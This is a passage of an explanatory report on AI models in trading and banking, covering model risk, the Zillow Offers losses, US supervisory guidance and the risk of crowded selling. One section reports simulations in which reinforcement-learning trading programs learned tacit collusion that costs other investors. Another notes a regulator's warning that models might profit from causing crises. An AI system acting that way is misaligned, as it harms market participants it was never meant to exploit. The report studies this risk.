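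A fund can allow for uncertain forecasts by trading on only part of each one. Suppose stocks' true expected returns typically differ from the average by 1 percentage point, and a model forecasts that one stock will return 2 points more than average, with a standard error of 2 points. The best estimate is 2 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.4 points above average, so the fund should take a fifth of the position it would take if it trusted the raw forecast.

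### Vendors' models and manipulated data

A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data, and the vendor may change it without the bank noticing. One safeguard is to rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly, since unexpected changes in the answers suggest that the model has changed. When a language model is updated, the old backtest no longer describes the model in use. Repeating the backtest on the same years may introduce look-ahead bias, because the new version usually has a later training cutoff and may have been trained on data from those years.

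The bank can negotiate advance notice of changes and run its own simple model alongside the vendor's. Vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to the same American Banker article, so a bank that pays $1 million a year for a model and loses $50 million because of it would bear at least $49 million of the loss. Under guidance that regulators proposed in September, banks would also remain liable for what their providers do, as Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains. The agencies have since extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

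Outsiders can also tamper with the data a model uses. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 fell by about 1% before recovering within minutes. Researchers have found that much subtler changes to news text or order data can alter a trading model's forecast. They mostly attacked their own models in simulations, so their work shows that the weakness exists but not how often anyone exploits it.

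A firm should be suspicious when one input moves a forecast sharply and no other source confirms that input. It can require a second source before trading, or limit how far any single input can change a position.

### Zillow: a bad forecast and too many houses

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018, using an algorithm to help set its offers. Houses are much harder to sell than stocks, but Zillow was still trading on a price forecast, since it made money only if it could resell a home for more than the purchase price plus costs. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers.

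In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. For the full year, Zillow reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million for its Homes segment and a net loss of $528 million overall. The write-down is a better guide to what the pricing errors cost, because the segment's loss also includes the costs of running the business.

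Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts, saying in a statement that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Michigan Public, 2021). ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* gives a second reason, that the business would have needed too much capital.

Bank of America analysts examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and listed for sale, and concluded that it had vastly overpaid in some cities (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). GeekWire's *How homeowners defeated Zillow's AI, ultimately leading to Zillow Offers' demise* argues that a rising market had hidden such errors. Suppose Zillow pays $312,000 for a home worth $300,000. If prices rise by 1.5% a month, the home is worth about $318,000 after four months, and Zillow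 makes about $6,000 before costs. If prices stay flat, it loses $12,000 before costs. The pricing error is the same in both cases, so profit was a poor warning sign, and an independent valuation on the day of purchase would have been a better one.

A company that buys homes at prices set by an algorithm can also lose money because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose the algorithm overvalues half of all $300,000 homes by $15,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount. Its average error is zero, but if only the owners of overvalued homes accept, the company overpays by $15,000 on every purchase. Amit Seru, a Stanford finance professor, describes this problem, called adverse selection, in a Stanford GSB article and suggests that such companies stick to standard houses that are easy to value. Testing the algorithm on all the homes in a city would not reveal the problem.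 An options desk that quotes prices from a neural network faces the same risk, because customers will trade when the quote is wrong in their favour.

The size of the loss also depended on how many homes Zillow bought. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032. The $304 million write-down averages about $31,000 per home bought. At that rate, the write-down would have been about $95 million if Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold. This estimate is rough, because the forecasts probably also influenced how many homes Zillow bought. Still, a limit on unsold homes would have prevented much of the loss without any improvement in the algorithm.

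Zillow had also expanded faster than its rival Opendoor. According to a *Free exchange* column, Opendoor was in only six markets after three years and later reached 44, while Zillow added almost as many in half the time. The column repeats a former employee's allegation that managers pushed for generous offers to catch up. If that is true, some of what looks like forecast error was deliberate overpayment. Neither Opendoor nor Offerpad, another rival, reported similar trouble that November, so an unpredictable housing market can't be the whole explanation.

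### What explanation methods can tell a risk manager

Explanation methods estimate how much each signal contributed to a forecast. One popular measure, the Shapley value, is the average change in the expected forecast when a signal's value is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the signals one at a time. It is hard to interpret when signals are correlated.

Suppose a model's forecast equals a stock's six-month return, measured in standard deviations from the average, and ignores its twelve-month return. The two returns have a correlation of 0.9, and for one stock the six-month return is 2.0 and the twelve-month return is 1.8. There are two common ways to fill in a signal the method has not yet revealed.

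| Method for filling in a hidden signal | Credit to six-month return | Credit to twelve-month return |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a random value from the data | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Estimate it from the signals already revealed | 1.19 | 0.81 |

With random values, the credit matches what the model computes, but a more complicated model might be judged on combinations that never occur in the market, such as a very high six-month return with a very low twelve-month one. With estimated values, the twelve-month return gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it, because it helps predict the other signal.

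Retraining can also change the explanation without changing the trades much. If the new version gives each of the two signals a weight of one half, its forecasts have a correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. But under the random-value method, a signal that previously had no influence would now appear as important as the other.

Another approach is to shuffle one signal's values among the stocks and measure how much the forecasts change. If a model spreads its weight equally over ten nearly identical signals, shuffling one has 1% of the effect of shuffling all ten together, measured by the squared change in the forecast. Each signal therefore seems unimportant, even when the forecast depends entirely on the group. A risk manager should test correlated signals as a group.

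These methods can show that a model depends almost entirely on recent price trends, or on a variable whose value nobody knew at the time, but not whether the relation will last. Being able to read the whole model doesn't solve this, since the short formulas that imitate learned hedges failed in the same years as the networks.

### The US guidance for banks

For banks, supervisors provide an outside check. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main US guidance on models, SR 11-7, in 2011. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with shorter guidance, known as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The table draws on a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

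| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to banks with assets of | $1 billion or more | Over $30 billion |
| Backtesting of value at risk | Detailed discussion | No detailed discussion |
| Early-warning metrics | Detailed discussion | No detailed discussion |
| People who validate models | Detailed treatment of their independence | Rigour matters more than where they sit in the organisation |
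| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed | Excluded |

The new guidance still advises banks to test models before use, monitor them afterwards and have independent experts challenge them. It also advises each bank to consider whether several of its models share data or assumptions, though not whether other firms use similar ones. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

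The guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a pricing network or a set of boosted trees, but not a language model that labels headlines. If a language model writes a trading signal and boosted trees use it, the guidance covers only the trees. The guidance also does not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether a reinforcement-learning program that places its own hedges counts as agentic.

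### The case for flexibility and the gap it leaves

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change, arguing that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, complained that the old guidance predated generative AI and had created regulatory uncertainty, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). This criticism has some merit, because a full validation before first use suits a fixed pricing formula better than a language model that its vendor updates every few weeks. But not all of the industry had wanted to start over. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) still called the old guidance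 an effective foundation, including for AI, and asked for clarification.

The American Banker article accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed them without a replacement. Its main concern is agents that pass work to one another, so that one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five will be right 77% of the time. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general asked Congress in September to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

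In April the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still planned on July 9, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it had apparently not appeared by early December.

Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that routine bank examinations already include questions about AI governance, vendors and kill switches. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

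The most substantial addition came on November 4, when the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic AI, including its use in market activities. It suggests judging a system by the harm it could do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can initiate payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. For systems with more serious consequences, the framework suggests testing how the bank would suspend them and what it would use instead. But it creates no new requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, and it applies only to OCC examinations.

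Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied five model-risk principles to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. One of the principles is independent validation, and each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole model-risk framework. The principles do not exclude generative AI.

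Neither country's bank guidance applies to hedge funds, although the banks that lend to them can demand collateral and limit their borrowing. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission can act when a fund manager fails its clients. In January 2025 it announced $90 million in penalties against the manager Two Sigma, which had taken years to fix known weaknesses in its investment models. An employee had made unauthorised changes to some of the models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out.

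## Could many similar models destabilise markets?

A fund can control its own model well and still lose money because other funds hold the same stocks and have to sell them. Traders call this crowding, and it is the most direct way similar models could turn one firm's loss into a market-wide fall. In experiments, trading programs have also learned to coordinate with one another, sometimes at other investors' expense and sometimes at their own.

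### How one fund's loss spreads

Two funds can end up with the same positions without copying each other, because they buy the same price and accounting data, train their models on the same history and read the same papers. Gu and colleagues found that different methods tend to rely on the same signals, so even funds that use different methods can favour the same stocks.

Suppose fund A and fund B each have $100 million of investors' money, borrow $200 million and hold $300 million of the same stocks. Their lenders limit their holdings to three times their capital. Fund A loses $10 million on an unrelated currency trade. Its capital is now $90 million, so it can hold only $270 million of stocks and has to sell $30 million. If every $30 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, fund B loses $3 million, although its forecasts haven't changed. Fund B's capital falls to $97 million and its limit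 to $291 million, so it has to sell $6 million. Fund A also has to sell again, because its remaining stocks have fallen too.

| Round | Fund A sells | Fund B sells | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.0 million | none | 1.00% |
| 2 | $5.4 million | $6.0 million | 0.38% |
| 3 | $2.0 million | $2.2 million | 0.14% |
| 4 | $0.7 million | $0.8 million | 0.05% |

By the time the selling dies out, the price is down about 1.6% and fund B has lost $4.7 million. The size of each round depends on three things:

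next price fall = (L − 1) · H · λ · (last price fall)

where L is the ratio of holdings to capital, H is the total value of the shared holdings and λ is the fall in price for each dollar sold. In the example, each fall is about 0.38 times the last one, so the spiral fades. With five such funds the factor would start at 0.98, and the selling would go on for a long time unless other investors stepped in to buy. The price impact λ also tends to rise in a crisis, when dealers are less willing to trade. If it doubled in the two-fund example, the total fall would be about 6.5% instead of 1.6%.

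A firm may have to sell even if it has lost nothing. Many firms limit their value at risk (VaR), which rises with forecast volatility. In the earlier GARCH example, a 3% fall in the index raised the volatility forecast from 1% to 1.34%. A firm at its VaR limit would then have to cut its position by about a quarter. A more accurate volatility model doesn't solve this problem, because if every firm has one, they may all reach their limits on the same day.

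### August 2007

From 7 to 9 August 2007, many US quantitative stock funds lost heavily at the same time, although the S&P 500 rose on the first two days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple trading strategy using public prices. The strategy bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on the three days, then gained 5.92% on 10 August.

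A fund that followed this rule with four times the exposure would have lost about a quarter of its capital by the evening of 9 August. The next day's rebound would have reduced the loss to about 7% if the fund had kept its positions, but not if its lenders had forced it to sell at the bottom.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments, and that this forced funds with similar portfolios to do the same. The rebound supports this explanation, because losses caused by bad news about the companies would probably not have reversed in a day. The stability of the index also supports it, because a long-short fund that cuts its positions sells some stocks and buys others back, which can ruin its competitors without moving the average price much.

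The simulated rule uses no machine learning. Crowding was already dangerous with simple models, so the question is whether AI makes portfolios more alike or speeds up forced selling.

### The losses of 2026

Goldman Sachs lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, so it can see their daily results. It tracks stock pickers, systematic funds (which trade by computer model) and multi-strategy funds (which divide their money among many teams). From Covid to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 they did so on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026).

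A worse day followed on 22 October. Stock pickers lost 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*. It was the first time since the pandemic that all three had lost more than 1% in a day.

Counting days above a fixed threshold is a rough way to measure crowding. If funds borrow more, the same market move causes a larger percentage loss, even if their portfolios are no more alike than before. The price pattern on 15 October is better evidence. By mid-morning, the stocks that hedge funds most often owned had fallen by 1.8 standard deviations, while those they most often shorted had risen by 1.2, according to 许 (2026), in *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”，量化基金遭遇8月以来最惨一日*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. A general market fall would have pulled both groups down. Momentum strategies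 fell by 3.4 standard deviations. This is what one would expect if many funds were closing similar positions. (The article puts the stock pickers' loss that day at 0.5%, which would be too small to count as one of the three days. AsiaOne's figure is 0.9%, which fits Goldman's statement.)

许 also reports a Goldman executive's view that three "once in five years" events in ten months mean that hedge funds' VaR models systematically underestimate extreme risk. The chance of three or more such events in ten months would be less than 0.1% if they were independent, but volatile days tend to cluster, so a model that gave the right long-run frequency could still have three breaches in a bad year. The three events are a good reason to check whether the models adjust quickly enough, but they don't prove the models wrong.

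Over the whole of October, stock pickers lost 3.5% and systematic funds 3.6%. It was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. Funds sold about $20 billion of technology stocks in two weeks. Across all their share sales, sales of stocks they already owned outnumbered new short sales by four to one, which suggests that they were mainly reducing risk rather than betting on a further fall.

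The hedge fund industry as a whole did not lose much in October. Caixin's *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损 中国私募股票策略跌超一成* (2026) reports that a broad hedge fund index lost 1.36% that month, about half its 2.78% loss in March.

Chinese quantitative funds fared much worse. All six of the long-only strategies that China Merchants Futures tracks lost more than 10% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026). Much of this came from the fall in the wider market, as the CSI 300 index had its worst month in more than a decade. But all six strategies also trailed their benchmark indices, by up to 4.4 percentage points. Market-neutral funds, which use short positions to cancel out the market, lost 3% to 5%. Those losses are more informative about crowding, although the cost of the short positions may explain part of them.

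The selling continued in November. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 by 6.4%, its sharpest fall since March 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. JPMorgan data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* show that hedge funds lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025.

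### Crowding in AI shares is not crowding by AI models

These events involved AI in the sense that funds owned too many shares in AI companies, but that is not evidence that AI models caused the losses, because human fund managers can buy Nvidia for the same reasons as everyone else, and a portfolio chosen by a neural network may contain no technology stocks.

The reported triggers were also ordinary news. In October, US inflation data raised expectations for interest rates, and investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off soon. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, linked the fall on 5 November to the US midterm elections and their possible effect on data centres.

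If similar models had been the main cause, systematic funds should have done much worse than funds run by people. Globally, the difference in October was 0.1 percentage points. In China, Caixin reports that long-only quantitative funds lost 13.93%, compared with 11.35% for private stock funds as a whole. This larger gap could also come from owning more small-company shares or holding less cash. Some Chinese managers who choose stocks themselves also had double-digit losses, according to Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October AI selloff*.

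The order of events in mid-October also suggests that human selling spread to the models' positions rather than the reverse, though daily returns can't show who sold first. Stock pickers lost money on every day of that week. Systematic funds were the only group in Goldman's data to make a profit on Wednesday the 14th, of 0.5%, and their big loss came a day later.

Not all firms that rely on models lost money. Among quantitative managers, D. E. Shaw's main fund gained 0.7% in October and Quantedge gained 7.2%. Trend-following funds, which mostly use fixed rules, had their worst week in two years, according to Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026). All of these are called "systematic", and public data don't separate funds that use machine learning from those that don't.

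### How much trading uses machine learning?

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) attributes 60–70% of share trading in the US and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning, citing a 2025 report by Foucault and colleagues. That figure is probably too high. Similar estimates have circulated for years for algorithmic trading of all kinds, most of which needs no machine learning. For example, a program that splits an order for 100,000 shares into 500 equal pieces and sends one every minute is only following a fixed schedule. The 60–70% is better treated as a rough upper limit for trading based on machine learning.

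The risk of a spiral of forced selling depends on the value of the shared holdings and how much of it funds bought with borrowed money. A share of trading volume, even an accurate one, is a poor guide to either. A market maker that buys $500 million of shares and sells them all the same day adds $1 billion to trading volume but has nothing left to sell in a crisis. A fund that holds $1 billion of shares for a year adds almost nothing to daily volume, yet it could be a large forced seller.

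In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms used some form of AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Most uses of AI at these firms are unrelated to trading. Reinforcement learning has reached some markets, though. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, mention that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it.

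### Programs that learn to share the profit

Dou and colleagues tested whether trading programs could learn to avoid competing with each other. In their simulated market, the informed traders are a few reinforcement-learning programs. They cannot communicate, and their only inputs are the asset's value and its price in the last round. Some of the other traders buy and sell at random, others respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price.

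Traders can each make more money if they all buy less. In a simple example, two traders know that a stock priced at $100 is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,333 shares, the price rises to $106.67 and each makes about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $105 and each makes $12,500. But this restraint is hard to sustain, because a trader who expects the other to buy 2,500 shares can make about $14,100 by buying 3,750.

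The traders can solve this problem by both threatening to compete hard for a while if the price goes well above $105. Cheating then gains about $1,600 once and costs about $1,400 in each later round of competition, so two rounds are enough to make it unprofitable. The programs learned such price-trigger strategies without anyone designing them. The method works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise either cheating or random purchases could explain a price of $106. Prices must also not respond too efficiently to the asset's value.

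In noisier markets the programs still made more than competitive profits, but for a less impressive reason. They use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Leaving aside later rewards, the estimate changes after each round by

new estimate = old estimate + α · (latest profit − old estimate)

where α is the speed of learning. Suppose aggressive trading earns $12,000 on average but with large swings, and cautious trading earns a steady $11,000. With α = 0.2, one loss of $10,000 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading from $12,000 to $7,600. The program switches to cautious trading and rarely tries the aggressive version again, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. After a lucky win, by contrast, it keeps trading aggressively and the estimate soon corrects itself. If all the programs become too cautious in this way, they compete less and all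 earn more. The researchers call the price-trigger version collusion through "artificial intelligence" and this one collusion through "artificial stupidity".

In both versions, prices reflect the asset's value less closely and other investors pay more to trade. The extra profit comes mainly from investors who respond only to the price in the version with price triggers, and from those who trade at random in the version with biased learning.

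Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, usually with wrongful intent. The Wharton paper's own abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. Changing the name would not make prices more accurate, but it matters legally, because a regulator that has to prove an agreement would find none. The objection is strongest for the biased-learning version, in which the programs merely share a mistake. It is weaker for price triggers, where each program holds back because the others would retaliate, much as cartel members do.

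### Programs that run for the exit

Anand and colleagues studied a different danger, a run on a mutual fund. Each simulated investor decides whether to stay in the fund or redeem (sell their shares back to it). If too many redeem, the fund can fail and those who stayed may get nothing. In a strong enough economy, the fund survives even if everyone redeems, so nobody has a reason to leave. In a weak enough economy, it fails whatever investors do. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do.

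When Q-learning programs played the investors, they all redeemed, even in a strong economy. This happened because of the same biased learning as in the noisy trading market. Suppose redeeming always pays 1.00, while staying pays 1.20 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, when there is a default, for an average of 1.08. With α = 0.1, a single default lowers the estimate for staying from 1.08 to 0.97. The program then prefers to redeem, so it no longer sees the payoffs from staying that would raise its estimate again. This excessive caution makes all the investors worse off, although it raised everyone's profits in the trading experiment.

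Language models in the same role never redeemed when the economy was strong. When it was neither strong nor weak, their decisions were unpredictable, because identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do and acted on them. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy made their predictions more alike and led them to the same decision. The Q-learning programs did not use this information.

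More agreement among investors does not necessarily make a fund safer. If half the investors redeem at random, the fund may survive, but if clearer information leads all of them to redeem, it may not. When investors agree, though, a supervisor could predict when a run would happen.

### How far do the simulations apply?

These experiments show that harmful coordination is possible without any plan, and Dou and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept. Real markets differ from the experiments in ways that mostly make such coordination harder. All the traders in their simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues consider helpful for collusion but not strictly necessary. Collusion through price triggers also weakened as the number of informed traders grew, and real markets have a great many. Simulated programs can also practise under fixed rules,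 whereas the rules of real markets change.

Dou and colleagues argue that no trader would break the arrangement by adopting a better algorithm, because rivals would respond with better ones until nobody made much profit. I find this unconvincing because a firm that keeps its algorithm secret can profit until the others catch up, and trading firms spend heavily on this kind of advantage.

The hedging programs and stock-picking models described earlier also learn differently. They learn from past data or simulated prices, not by trial and error against live competitors, so they can't learn to punish a rival who doesn't appear in the training data. But they can still end up with the same positions as each other, which makes crowding seem a more realistic concern than collusion for the models now in common use.

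Language models are a harder case because copies of the same model can make different trades. Across many accounts, though, the random differences largely cancel out and any shared tendency remains. If 1,000 accounts use one model and each has an independent 60% chance of selling on some piece of news, about 600 will sell, give or take 15. Heavy selling by the group would be almost certain, even though any single account's choice would look unpredictable.

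### Official warnings and the case for AI as a stabiliser

Regulators take the risk seriously. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in the major economies, listed more closely correlated markets among the main dangers of AI, along with dependence on a few providers, cyberattacks and poorly controlled models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said that a model might learn to make crises more likely because it profits from them. In December 2025 scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, listed the uniformity of models among the features of AI that could add to systemic risk.

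These are warnings about what could happen, based largely on theory and on earlier crises such as 2007. They are useful for deciding what to monitor, but don't show how likely a crisis is.

AI could also make markets more stable. A forced sale moves prices less if someone is ready to buy, and a program that quickly identifies a sale as forced can buy before the price has fallen far. In August 2007 such a buyer would have made money on the rebound. If models cost less to build, more firms could also develop their own strategies, with different data and time horizons. Hedge funds' results in October 2026 show some variety already. Nearly a third of the funds in Goldman's data avoided a loss on 22 October, and over the month funds bought healthcare and property shares while they sold technology.

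Programs that supply liquidity may stop doing so when it is most needed, because they have risk limits of their own. If volatility doubles, a VaR limit halves the amount a program can hold, so one that was buying the day before may start selling. Low trading costs in a normal month are therefore poor evidence that someone will buy in a crash. Having many models adds little diversity if most of them learned from the same prices to follow the same trends.

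### What safeguards can do

Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall, could limit excessive selling. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's exchange halted trading for 20 minutes after its main index, the KOSPI, fell by more than 8% soon after the opening, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. Shortly after trading resumed, the exchange also imposed a separate curb on computer-driven selling, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026).

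A trading pause gives buyers time to arrive and lets firms check whether a price is a mistake. It doesn't reduce anyone's debts or holdings, so a fund that is over its limit before the pause will still be over it afterwards. A pause helps only if traders can respond to what they learn during it. The Q-learning investors in the mutual fund experiment ignored new information, so a pause alone would probably not have changed their decision.

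Market-wide circuit breakers also miss the kind of crisis that hit quantitative funds in 2007. US exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. A long-short unwind can cause heavy losses while the index barely moves, and even the 4.4% fall on 5 November was well short of the threshold. US exchanges also have price limits for single stocks, but these respond to sudden jumps rather than losses of 1% or 2% a day across hundreds of stocks.

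Stress tests can look for this danger if they cover many firms at once. If fund B tests itself against a 1% fall in its stocks, it finds a loss of $3 million. It would need to know about fund A to find the actual loss of $4.7 million. The Bank of England ran a test across firms in 2023 and 2024, asking about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a market shock and then to one another's responses. With trading models, a supervisor could go further and have firms run the models on the same scenario. This would produce the models' actual orders, whereas a fund manager can only guess what he or she would do in a crash. The results are less reliable for a model that keeps learning after the test, or for a language model that answers differently each time.

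The new US bank guidance doesn't cover models shared between firms. If firms disclosed these models, supervisors could see which firms depend on the same vendor. This would help most if a vendor's faulty update could affect 40 banks on the same morning. Disclosure is less useful for measuring crowding, because funds can own the same stocks or different ones whether or not they use the same model. Data on positions and borrowing measure the danger more directly. Supervisors should receive these data in confidence, because a trader who knows that a fund is close to its limit can profit by selling first.

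Limits on borrowing weaken the spiral itself. If funds A and B could hold only twice their capital instead of three times, fund A's $10 million loss would force it to sell $20 million instead of $30 million, and each later price fall would be about 13% as large as the one before. The total fall would be about 0.8%, half as much as with the higher limit. Such limits would reduce profits in good years, and they work the same way whether a person or a neural network chose the stocks.
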